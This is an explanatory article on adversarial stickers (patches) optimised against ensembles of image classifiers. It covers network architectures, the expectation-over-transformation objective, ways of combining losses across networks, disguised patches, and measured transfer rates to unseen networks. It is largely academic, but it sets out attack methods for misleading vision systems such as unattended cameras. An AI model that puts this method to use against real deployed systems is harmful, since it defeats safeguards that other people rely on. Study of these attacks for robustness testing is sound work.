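# Adversarial stickers that fool several image classifiers at once

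## What is an adversarial sticker, and what kind of network does it attack?

An adversarial sticker is a visible pattern, printed on paper or pasted into an image file, that makes an image classifier misclassify the picture it appears in. An attacker finds the pattern by numerical optimisation, usually with one particular wrong class in mind, so that a photograph of a beagle with the sticker in one corner is classified as "toaster". The sticker doesn't need to cover the beagle, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the photograph will show. Most papers call it an adversarial patch.

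The maker of a sticker often doesn't know which network will process the photograph, so there is interest in stickers that fool several networks at once, including networks the maker had no access to. Most of the direct measurements were made on convolutional neural networks. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say these networks were dominant from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, a different design, took over from 2021.

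### From pixels to 1,000 probabilities

A classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list used here comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition based on ImageNet, which began in 2010. The competition's classification task has 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million pictures for training and 50,000 for validation.

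The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, say 5 by 5 pixels by 3 colour channels. The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the value beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats this. A 32 by 32 pixel picture has 28 positions across and 28 down, so one filter yields a 28 by 28 grid of sums. A layer with six filters yields a 28 by 28 grid with six numbers in each cell. That grid is the layer's feature map, and the six numbers in one cell are a feature vector, with one entry, or channel, per filter. The network then applies a simple non-linear step, most often one that sets every negative number to zero, because a stack of convolutions alone would amount to a single linear operation.

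Training sets the filters' weights. As Li and colleagues show, filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges at a certain angle or to opposing colours, and filters in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Deeper filters can respond to larger structures because each layer after the first runs its filters over the previous layer's feature map, so each of its cells depends on a wider patch of the picture. With L layers of K by K filters, each moving one pixel at a time, a cell in the last layer depends on a square 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters cover 7 pixels, and covering a picture 224 pixels wide would take 112 layers. Designers therefore shrink the feature maps along the way, either by moving the filter two pixels at a time or by adding a pooling layer, which replaces each block of cells, typically 2 by 2, with its largest value (max pooling)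 or its mean (average pooling).

A convolutional filter has the same weights at every position, so when a pattern moves across the picture, the response to it moves across the feature map and otherwise stays much the same. A sticker that produces a strong response in the top left corner should therefore produce a similar one in the bottom right.

The last layers turn the final feature map into 1,000 class scores, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, which can be any numbers at all. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

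p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

If a network had only three classes and scored an image 5 for "beagle", 2 for "toaster" and 1 for "tennis ball", softmax would give the beagle 94 percent. Raising the toaster's score to 9, with the others unchanged, would give the toaster 98 percent and the beagle 2. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by adding evidence for a wrong class, without removing any for the right one.

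### VGG, ResNet and Inception

Three families of network recur in the sticker experiments. The simplest is VGG, named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) uses 3 by 3 filters throughout, in 13 convolutional layers for VGG16 and 16 for VGG19. Three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 7 by 7 filters, with fewer weights and two extra non-linear steps. Five max-pooling layers reduce the 224 by 224 input to a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output has its own weight for every input. The first alone connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs and has about 103 million of VGG16's 138 million weights.

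ResNet50 was designed to address a problem with training deep networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its training pictures. They fixed this with skip connections, which they call shortcuts. A block of layers computes a function F(x) of its input x, and the skip connection adds x back, so the block outputs F(x) + x. If a block should barely change its input, training only has to push F towards zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network had an error rate of 25.0 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for the 18-layer one. ResNet50 starts with a layer of 7 by 7 filters, followed by 16 blocks, each with a 1 by 1, a 3 by 3 and another 1 by 1 convolution. The last block outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Global average pooling averages each channel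 over the 49 cells, and a single fully connected layer turns the 2,048 averages into class scores.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the Inception family of networks. An Inception module sends the same feature map through parallel branches with filters of different sizes, plus a pooling branch, and stacks the results as channels of one new map. For version 3, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, split the large filters into smaller ones that need less computation, such as two 3 by 3 layers in place of a 5 by 5 layer, or a 1 by 7 layer followed by a 7 by 1 layer. Inception v3 takes an input of 299 by 299 pixels and produces a final feature map that is an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 channels. Like ResNet50, it averages that grid and computes the class scores with a single layer. It has fewer than 25 million weights.

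The families differ in how information travels through them and in how they turn the last grid into scores. VGG has separate weights for each cell of that grid, while the other two average over the cells. All three use deep stacks of mostly small filters and are trained on the same ImageNet pictures with the same 1,000 labels. Because they share these labels, a common attack can target the same answer, such as "toaster", on all of them. Their input sizes also differ, but this is a minor problem. A sticker 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture has to be about 67 pixels wide in a 299-pixel one to cover the same share.

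### Faint perturbations and visible stickers

Adversarial stickers are a later kind of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a network get it wrong. In the classic kind, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of such attacks (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with a photograph that VGG19 labels "robin" with 98 percent confidence. An invisible change of at most 4 steps per pixel, on a colour scale of 0 to 255, is enough to change the label.

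A faint attack adds a perturbation δ to the picture x and keeps every entry of δ below a small limit ε. A sticker changes only the pixels inside its outline, but it may change them by any amount. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values, and the faint attack may shift every one of them by up to 4. A sticker 50 pixels square covers 5 percent of the picture and may replace each of the 7,500 values under it with any value from 0 to 255.

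Which of the two suits an attacker depends on what the attacker can access. Shifting every pixel by a precise and tiny amount normally requires access to the image file after the camera has produced it and before the classifier reads it. Someone with that kind of access to a security system may have simpler options. A person standing in front of the camera can't change the file but can put an object into the scene, where it will appear in the image. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) describes this situation, in which the attacker controls only the physical things that the picture captures. However, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that a faintly perturbed picture can still fool a classifier after printing, though the attacker had to print the whole picture, including the background.

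The drawback of a sticker is that people can see it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adversarial Patch*, the paper that introduced the toaster sticker, that this matters less than one would think, because many systems run without a person checking each input and a passer-by might take the sticker for art. Their argument rests on plausibility, as they ran no test with human observers. It seems right for an unattended camera but doubtful for a checkpoint with a guard.

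### Goals, access and measures

A perturbation or sticker is universal if it works on many pictures, not just the one it was computed for. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea with faint patterns that cover the whole image. A universal sticker also has to work in different positions, because the attacker can't be sure where in the frame it will land.

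A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a class the attacker chose, called the target class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. The difference is large on ImageNet, where each picture has 999 wrong labels and only one is the target.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the target's score would rise if a given pixel changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. Guo and colleagues also count an attack as black-box when the attacker sends trial pictures to the network and studies its outputs. A transferred sticker doesn't require such queries. The attacker optimises it on a training ensemble of available networks, then uses it unchanged on an unseen network, meaning one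 that had no part in the optimisation. The sticker transfers if it succeeds on the unseen network.

Brown and colleagues used five networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, Inception v3 and Xception, a relative of Inception. In the white-box version, they trained one sticker on all five and tested it on the same five. In the black-box version, they trained on four and tested on the fifth. The fifth network could still closely resemble one used in training. When VGG16 is left out, for example, the ensemble still includes VGG19, which differs only in having three more convolutional layers.

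Two measures cover most of the results. The targeted success rate is the share of stickered pictures that the network assigns to the target class. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly. It is tempting to read one off the other. A made-up set of 100 pictures, none of which shows a toaster, makes it plain why that fails:

| The network's answer | No sticker | Sticker A | Sticker B |
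|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| "Toaster" (the target) | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Some other wrong label | 20 | 68 | 5 |

Sticker A cuts accuracy from 80 to 30 percent, but its targeted success rate is 2 percent, so it is nearly useless for making the network say "toaster". Some of the damage may not come from the optimised pattern, since a blank card of the same size would also hide parts of some objects. Sticker B does make the network say "toaster", as its maker wanted. A high targeted success rate implies low accuracy, since 90 "toaster" answers out of 100 leave at most 10 correct ones, but the reverse does not hold, since 70 wrong answers need not include a single "toaster".

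Success rates are easy to confuse because papers define them differently. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, "attack success rate" means the share of pictures classified as the chosen class when the attack is targeted, and the share misclassified as anything when it isn't, so sticker A's rate could be reported as 2 percent or 70 percent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a different figure, the fooling rate, which is the share of pictures whose label changes, whether or not the first label was right.

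Their results show how different the two goals can be in practice. A faint pattern that they computed for VGG19 alone, with no pixel value shifted by more than 10 steps, changed the label of 78 percent of validation pictures on VGG19 itself. It also changed 58 percent on ResNet152, a deeper sibling of ResNet50, and 54 percent on GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. This transfer is considerable but untargeted, and on GoogLeNet most pictures ended up in a few "dominant" classes that nobody had picked. Such figures are not a reliable forecast for stickers, which cover a small region and usually aim at one class.

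### From faint noise to the toaster

The survey credits the discovery of adversarial examples to a group around Christian Szegedy, later the first author of the Inception v3 paper. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, appeared at a conference in 2014. For some years afterward, most research dealt with faint changes to image files.

In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames with an optimised pattern that let the wearer either escape recognition by a face-recognition system (an untargeted attack) or pass for another person (a targeted one). They worked mainly in the white-box setting, but also showed how similar techniques could be used in a black-box one. The frames were visible and local, like a sticker, but they weren't universal. Brown and colleagues point out that each pair was made for one attacker's face and assumed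 a fixed orientation. In 2017 other groups altered stop signs with posters and stickers, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Those attacks also changed how a network classified a particular object.

The toaster sticker of the same year did not have to be made for a particular object. Brown and colleagues optimised a pattern over random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, then tested it digitally and as a print on a table. One person could compute such a sticker and put it online, and anybody with a colour printer could use it. Brown and colleagues wrote that the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle, the other things in the scene or the type of classifier. The claim about the classifier is the boldest, because it holds only if a pattern optimised on some networks also works on networks its maker had no access to.

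## How is one sticker trained against several networks at once?

Training a network means adjusting its weights until it labels the training pictures correctly. Training a sticker works in much the same way, but the weights stay fixed and the sticker's pixels are adjusted until the network outputs the target class. Balis and Singh (2021) demonstrate this on VGG16 in *A Minimalist PyTorch Physical Adversarial Patch Attack*. They trace the gradient back through the frozen network and the steps that paste the sticker into the picture, then change only the sticker's colour values.

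### Pasting the sticker

Brown and colleagues describe the pasting with an operator, A(p, x, l, t), where p is the sticker, x is a picture, l is a location in the picture, and t is a transformation, such as rotating the sticker by 10 degrees and shrinking it to a third of the picture's width. The operator applies t to the sticker and places the result on x at l. Its output is an ordinary picture that any classifier can process.

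Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write out the arithmetic with a mask μ, an array of the same size as the picture that holds ones where the sticker lies and zeros elsewhere:

A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − μ) ⊙ x + μ ⊙ p′

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry, and p′ is the transformed sticker on a blank canvas the size of the picture. If a pixel has the value 40 in the picture and 200 in the sticker, the result is 200 where the mask is 1 and 40 where it is 0. Brown and colleagues used a round mask with a slightly soft edge in their code, so a pixel on the rim can have a mask value of 0.5 and a result of 120. The formula contains only additions and multiplications, so gradients can pass through it to the sticker. They are multiplied by the mask on the way, so pixels outside the sticker's outline have a gradient of zero and never change.

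The code sets a sticker's size as its diameter divided by the picture's width, but results are usually reported by the share of the picture's area that the sticker covers. A circle that covers a fraction a of a square picture has a diameter of 2√(a/π) times the picture's width. A sticker that covers 10 percent of the picture therefore has a diameter of 0.357 times the width, which is 80 pixels in a 224-pixel picture and 107 in a 299-pixel one.

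### The objective

Brown and colleagues look for the sticker p̂ that satisfies

p̂ = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- A(p, x, l, t) is the picture with the sticker in it.
- ŷ is the target class, and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the network assigns to it.
- log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.
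- E is the expected value, or average, over pictures x from a training set X, transformations t from a distribution T, and locations l from a distribution L.
- argmax_p picks the sticker p for which this average is highest.

Averaging over pictures makes the sticker universal, and averaging over t and l makes it work at different sizes, angles and positions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the paper with the 3D-printed turtle, introduced the second kind of averaging as expectation over transformation. Nobody can compute the average over every possible rotation and position, so each gradient step averages over a few random transformations instead. Over thousands of steps, these samples cover the range well.

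Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) show in *LaVAN* what happens without this averaging. They optimised small square stickers on Inception v3, each for one picture and one position. When they moved a sticker by one pixel, the network went back to the original label with high confidence. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, optimised faint perturbations over random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target classes, Inception v3 gave the target class for 96.4 percent of new random transformations. This was a digital white-box test with a separate perturbation for each picture, so it doesn't show whether the perturbations would fool unseen networks.

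Athalye and colleagues found that surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. A sticker can already change its pixels by any amount, so it would presumably need to cover more area to survive more transformations.

### One training step

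In the 2017 code, a single step against one network goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures and, for each one, a random size, rotation and position.
2. Transform the sticker, paste it into each picture, and clip any colour value that falls outside the valid range.
3. Run the network on the batch and compute the loss, which is −log Pr(ŷ | …) averaged over the pictures.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every colour value of the sticker.
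5. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate of 5, from the sticker.

Rotations go up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, and the sticker can be anywhere that keeps it inside the frame. In the runs against a single network, the diameter is drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1.0 of the picture's width, so the sticker covers more than a tenth of the picture in about 71 percent of the training examples. The runs against several networks use the code's default limits, which are 0.3 and 1.5 in *craft_attack_patch.py*, a later adaptation of the code for photographs of skin. If the 2017 defaults were the same, the ensemble sticker never covered less than about 7 percent of a training picture, although it was tested at sizes down to 1 percent.

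In the code's log of a 500-step run, the loss on ResNet50 starts at 15.8 with a plain grey sticker, a toaster probability of about one in 7.6 million. By step 450 the loss is 3.3, a probability of nearly 4 percent. These are typical values for a batch that includes very small stickers, which are the hardest to make work. The loss also varies a lot from step to step, partly because every step uses new pictures and sizes. On Inception v3, it was 0.13 at step 400 and 2.41 at step 450.

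### Adding up the losses of several networks

A sticker trained like this on one network often fails on others, so Brown and colleagues trained on four or five networks jointly. Pintor and colleagues write the ensemble version as a sum over M networks and J training pictures. With the symbols used so far, it is

p̂ = argmin_p E_{t∼T, l∼L} [ Σ_{m=1…M} Σ_{j=1…J} loss(A(p, x_j, l, t), ŷ; θ_m) ]

θ_m is the weights of network m, and x_j is picture j. The loss is cross-entropy, which for a single target class is −log Pr(ŷ | …). Minimising it is the same as maximising the log-probability, so with one network the formula reduces to the earlier one.

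Because of the logarithm, the optimiser can reduce the total loss most by raising the target-class probability in networks that the sticker does not yet fool. Suppose that three networks give the target class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 4.605, so the third network contributes about 85 percent of the total. Raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.1 would cut the total by 2.3, while raising the first network's from 0.9 to 1 would cut it by only 0.1.

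However, a network's share of the loss is not the same as its share of the push on the sticker. Gradient descent follows slopes, and the slope of −log p with respect to a network's target score is 1 − p in size. That is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 for the three networks, so the resistant one supplies about 62 percent of the push. (How this translates into pixel changes also depends on how strongly the pixels affect each network's score.)

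There are other ways to combine the networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, note that earlier attacks averaged the losses, the probabilities or the class scores before softmax. For the same three networks, the formulas give very different weights:

| Probability of the target | Share of the summed loss | Share of the push, summed losses | Share of the push, averaged probabilities | Share of the push, averaged scores |
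|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 6% | 26% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 31% | 71% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 62% | 3% | 33% |

Averaging the probabilities gives almost no weight to the resistant network, because softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to zero. Most of the optimisation would go into the network whose prediction is borderline. Averaging the scores treats all three networks alike, whether or not the sticker already fools them. Chen and colleagues average the scores in much of their work, which mostly concerns faint perturbations. For a sticker that has to work on every network in the ensemble, summing the losses has the clear advantage of concentrating on the weakest result, but one very resistant network can take up most of the optimisation.

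The networks take different input sizes, so the 2017 code keeps one master copy of the sticker at 299 by 299 pixels. Inception v3 and Xception use it at that resolution. For VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50, the code first resizes both the picture and the sticker to 224 by 224 pixels. Gradients pass back through the resizing, so the gradients from all five networks update the same master copy.

### One update for all networks, or one for each

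The ensemble formula doesn't specify when to change the sticker. In the journal version of *ImageNet-Patch* (2023), Pintor, Angioni and colleagues change it once per round. For each of 20 training pictures, they draw one random transformation and compute the gradient on each of three networks, keeping the sticker in the same place for all three. They then average the 60 gradients and use the result to change the sticker. They repeat this for 5,000 rounds, computing 300,000 gradients in total.

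Brown and colleagues' code instead takes the networks in turn. It makes one step against the first network, passes the changed sticker to the second for another step, and so on. Each network also gets its own random pictures and transformations. The black-box run has 500 rounds over four networks, or 2,000 steps. The white-box run has 1,000 rounds over five networks, or 5,000 steps, and took 63 minutes according to the log.

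| | Brown and colleagues, 2017 code | Pintor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training ensemble | ResNet50, Xception, Inception v3, VGG16, VGG19 (four of them in the black-box run) | AlexNet, ResNet18, SqueezeNet |
| Shape | Circle | Square |
| Size during training | 0.1 to 1.0 of the width in single-network runs, default limits in ensemble runs | Always 50 of 224 pixels |
| Rotation | Up to 22.5 degrees | Up to 22.5 degrees |
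| Position | Anywhere inside the frame | Up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction |
| Starting point | Plain grey | Random noise |
| Learning rate | 5 | 1 |
| Sticker changes after | Each network | All pictures and networks |

The two columns differ in so many ways that comparing the finished stickers would say little about the update scheme. Some algebra helps more. Take two networks whose losses have gradients g₁ and g₂ at the current sticker p, and a step size β. Accumulating the gradients gives the new sticker

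p − β(g₁ + g₂)

If the program takes the networks in turn, it computes the second gradient after the first step, at p − βg₁. For small steps, that gradient is approximately g₂ − βH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how g₂ changes as the pixels change. The new sticker is then

p − β(g₁ + g₂) + β²H₂g₁

The two schemes therefore differ only in the last term. Averaged over the two possible orders of the networks, that term equals β²/2 times the gradient of g₁·g₂. The dot product g₁·g₂ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Taking turns slightly favors stickers for which the same pixel changes work against both networks.

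Chen and colleagues use this effect deliberately, with a method borrowed from earlier work on training networks. They take a small step against each network in turn, then move further along the combined path. Under the approximations in their analysis, a larger dot product also lowers an upper bound on the distance between the current image and the nearest optimum for each network. An image close to the optimum for every network in the ensemble should be more likely to fool an unseen network.

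The 2017 sticker probably didn't benefit much from this. The algebra relies on small steps, but Brown and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 on colour values that run from −1 to 1. Their code also uses the networks in the same order every round, so the average over both orders doesn't apply, and the final change always comes from the last network in the list. They don't report a comparison with accumulated gradients. Taking turns is useful in practice because it is simple to program and changes the sticker more often for the same number of gradients.

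### Disguising the sticker

The objective doesn't reward a sticker for looking harmless, so Brown and colleagues describe a disguised version that must stay close to an image the attacker chooses. In its simplest form, the constraint is ‖p − p_orig‖_∞ < ε, which means that each colour value in the sticker p must differ from the corresponding value in the chosen image p_orig by less than ε.

The experiments used a softer version, in which the code adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared difference between the sticker and a tie-dye pattern. If the penalty's weight is zero, the pattern has no effect, and if it is high, the sticker stays very close to the pattern. Training also used a mask in the shape of a peace sign, which reduces the area the optimiser can change, and the result looks like something a person might put on a laptop.

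Brown and colleagues write that the disguised sticker keeps much of its power but has to be larger. Karmon and colleagues give figures from the 2017 results. In the white-box setting, an undisguised sticker needed to cover about 10 percent of the picture to succeed in about 90 percent of the tests, and a disguised one needed about 35 percent for a similar result. In a 224-pixel picture, the diameter grows from 80 to about 150 pixels. The larger size removes much of the disguise's advantage, since a sticker two thirds as wide as the picture is hard to miss, whatever its pattern. An attacker who also wants to print the sticker has to keep to colours the printer can reproduce, which restricts the optimiser further.

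### Other losses and other ways to search

LaVAN, the method of Karmon and colleagues, keeps the gradient descent but changes the loss. Brown and colleagues maximise the log-probability of the target class, while LaVAN maximises the target's score minus the score of the class that the network originally gave, both taken before softmax. The stickers were 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 percent of a 299-pixel square picture, and stayed clear of the main object. For the universal version, each training step used a random picture from a set of 100 and a random position, but no rotation or change of size. With colour values in the normal range, these stickers made Inception v3 give the target class in 74 percent of attempts on new pictures, with the sticker always in the bottom right corner. This is a white-box result on a single network, and Karmon and colleagues say the stickers are specific to the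 network they were trained on. Their loss would also behave differently in an ensemble, because its slope with respect to the scores stays the same however well the sticker works. A network that the sticker already fools would therefore keep influencing the sticker as strongly as one that it doesn't fool. Scores can also have different scales in different networks, so anyone adding them would probably have to rescale them first.

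Another approach trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the sticker. In PS-GAN, from 2019, a discriminator network learns to tell generated stickers from natural images, while the generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the classifier. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, use a generator that starts from an ordinary image, which they call the seed. Its loss has three parts: the negative log-probability of the target class, the pixel difference between the sticker and the seed, and the difference between their feature maps in a frozen VGG16. The last two serve the same purpose as the tie-dye penalty, but the feature maps also compare larger structures. To choose the sticker's position in each picture, the method applies Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that contribute most to a class score, to a ResNet50. On DenseNet-121, a convolutional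 network, a 32-pixel sticker forced the target class in 99.7 percent of pictures at the chosen position and in 29 percent at a random one. An attacker who tapes a printed sticker to a wall can't choose its position in each picture. Kazoom and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the generator's loss includes the target's probability, so computing the gradient used to train it requires access to the attacked network or a substitute for it.

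Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, don't use the attacked network's gradients. They first use VGG19 to build a dictionary of textures, 30 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To describe a texture, they multiply the channels of a feature map with each other in pairs and add up the products over all positions. This gives a Gram matrix, which records which features occur together but not where. They group the matrices from many training pictures of a class into 30 clusters, and then optimise an image from random noise to match each cluster. They then search for an attack by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical reward. A small network picks a texture of the target class, a square piece of that texture and a position in the picture. The reward rises with the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the target class. If one square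 isn't enough, the search adds another.

With up to ten textured squares, each covering 4 percent of the picture, PatchAttack forced the target class on ResNet50 for 99.7 percent of 1,000 pictures. The squares covered 10 percent of the picture on average, and the search took about 8,600 queries per picture. Yang and colleagues also used the same kind of search to place plain grey rectangles, which brought ResNet50's accuracy down to zero while covering less than 7 percent of the picture. But even when the search could choose the colours and covered 18 percent of the picture, plain rectangles produced the target class for only 26 percent of pictures. The textured squares aren't universal, since the search starts again for every new picture. PatchAttack adapts to an unfamiliar network by querying it thousands of times, while an ensemble sticker has to work on that network unchanged.

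## How often does a sticker fool a network it was not trained on?

Measured targeted success rates on unseen convolutional networks range from 0.3 to 87 percent. The lowest rate was measured on networks trained to resist attacks, and the highest on a network that closely resembles one in the training ensemble. The experiments in between used different sticker sizes, target classes and definitions of success, so comparing their figures takes some care.

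### The 2017 test

Brown and colleagues ran four tests: a white-box test on all five networks, a black-box test on a fifth network held out of training, a test of a sticker on the single network it was trained on, and a control using an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each size, they digitally pasted the sticker or toaster picture at random places in 400 random ImageNet pictures and counted how often the network output "toaster". With 400 pictures, the measured rate is usually within about 5 percentage points of the true one.

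The control was a picture of the object itself, added to the photograph without any optimisation, and it rarely fooled the network. In the log of Brown and colleagues' released code, a toaster picture scaled to half the width of the photograph made Inception v3 output "toaster" for 1 of 16 photographs. "Toaster" was among the five most probable classes for 6 of them. A sticker of the same size, trained on Xception alone, succeeded on Xception for 15 of 16.

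The paper plots the held-out network's results as a curve without stating rates, but the log gives a rate for one black-box test. With a sticker trained on ResNet50, Xception, Inception v3 and VGG16, VGG19, which was not used in training, output "toaster" for 14 of 16 photographs, or 87 percent.

This is a weak test of transfer, mainly because the ensemble included VGG16, which has nearly the same architecture as VGG19. Holding out ResNet50 would have been a harder test, since none of the other four networks is a ResNet. The sticker was also large, since a circle half as wide as the picture covers about 20 percent of its area. The test pictures weren't new either, because the released code draws its training and test pictures from the same small pool. (Brown and colleagues used real ImageNet pictures for the paper but couldn't release them for licensing reasons.) And 14 successes out of 16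 are compatible with a true rate of about 62 to 98 percent.

### ImageNet-Patch

Pintor and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022. Their ImageNet-Patch is a set of ten ready-made stickers that anyone can paste into pictures to quickly estimate a network's resistance. The target labels are "soap dispenser", "cornet", "plate", "banana", "cup", "typewriter keyboard", "electric guitar", "hair spray", "sock" and "cellular phone". Each sticker measures 50 by 50 pixels, or 5 percent of the picture. They trained the stickers on an ensemble of AlexNet (an influential network from 2012), ResNet18 (a smaller version of ResNet50) and SqueezeNet (a network designed to have very few weights).

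The researchers pasted each sticker into 5,000 validation pictures, with random rotations and shifts, and ran the resulting 50,000 pictures through 127 networks. They give detailed figures for 15 of the networks. The last two columns of the table show how often the target class was the network's top prediction and how often it was in the top five.

| Network | Accuracy without sticker | Accuracy under attack | Target first | Target in top five |
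|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the training ensemble* | | | | |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| *Unseen, ordinary training* | | | | |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| *Unseen, adversarial training* | | | | |
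| ResNet-50, first version | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, third version | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| *Unseen, other training* | | | | |
| Three networks built or trained to tolerate ordinary image changes | 57–77% | 19–63% | 2.0–9.3% | 10–24% |
| Three networks trained on far more pictures | 74–84% | 51–77% | 0.8–10.4% | 7–36% |

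The targeted success rate averages 43 percent on the three training networks and 7 percent on the three ordinary unseen ones. The test set has an average of five pictures per class, so a perfect network that ignored the sticker would output "banana" for about 0.1 percent of the pictures. Inception v3's rate is about a hundred times that, and even MobileNet's is well above it, so the stickers do transfer. But an attacker who needs a specific wrong answer on a single attempt would still fail about nine times out of ten on the most susceptible of these unseen networks.

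The top-five rates are much higher. On Inception v3, the target class was the first answer for about a tenth of the pictures but among the first five for almost a third. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the stickers raise the target's score on unseen networks even where another class still wins. This could help someone improve the attack, since a somewhat larger sticker might turn a second or third place into a first. An attacker who has to use the existing sticker fails with a second place, unless the system also acts on its less probable answers.

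Far more pictures lost their correct label than received the target label. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 41.2 percent, a loss of about 28 pictures in every hundred. At least 17 of those 28 must have been given some other label, even if every "banana" or "sock" answer came from a picture the network had previously labelled correctly. MobileNet is a more extreme case, losing almost 20 percentage points of accuracy with a targeted success rate below 2 percent.

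The gap between causing any error and causing the intended one is widest for the three ResNet-50s with adversarial training, which here means training on faintly perturbed pictures. Their targeted success rates of 0.3 to 0.5 percent are close to what a sticker with no effect would get. Yet their accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points, so the stickers caused errors, but rarely the intended one. The three networks are also less accurate without an attack, and under attack none of them matched the ordinary MobileNet's 54.1 percent. In this comparison, they offer much better protection against a specific false label but no advantage in labeling pictures correctly.

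Results varied widely among the remaining six unseen networks. The most accurate of the 15, which was trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, lost only 6 points of accuracy and gave the target class for 0.8 percent of the pictures. Another network with extra training data gave the target class for 10.4 percent, about the same as Inception v3. One of the networks designed to tolerate ordinary image changes dropped from 56.6 to 19.1 percent accuracy, by far the worst result outside the ensemble. Its accuracy without a sticker is almost the same as AlexNet's, so it may be a modified AlexNet and therefore closely related to a network the sticker was trained on.

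Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, repeated the test with the same ten stickers on 5,000 pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their targeted success rates on the training networks are similar, at 26, 46 and 58 percent, and GoogLeNet's is 10.9 percent, compared with 9.0 in the earlier test. They also tested ordinary versions of three networks missing from the earlier detailed results: ResNet-50 (7.0 percent), Xception (8.3 percent) and VGG16 (11.7 percent). Surprisingly, the stickers succeeded less often on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, even though the training ensemble contained a ResNet and no VGG, so a shared family name is evidently a poor guide to how well a sticker will transfer.

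### How much of the damage comes from covering the picture?

Accuracy under attack can fall because the sticker's optimised pattern raises the scores of wrong classes, or because the sticker hides something the network needed. Many ImageNet classes look alike, such as breeds of dog, and a square over the animal's head can hide the only feature that distinguishes them. If a network gives one breed 45 percent and another 40, losing a little evidence for the first is enough to change the answer. A pasted square also adds sharp edges and colours unrelated to the scene, whatever its pattern.

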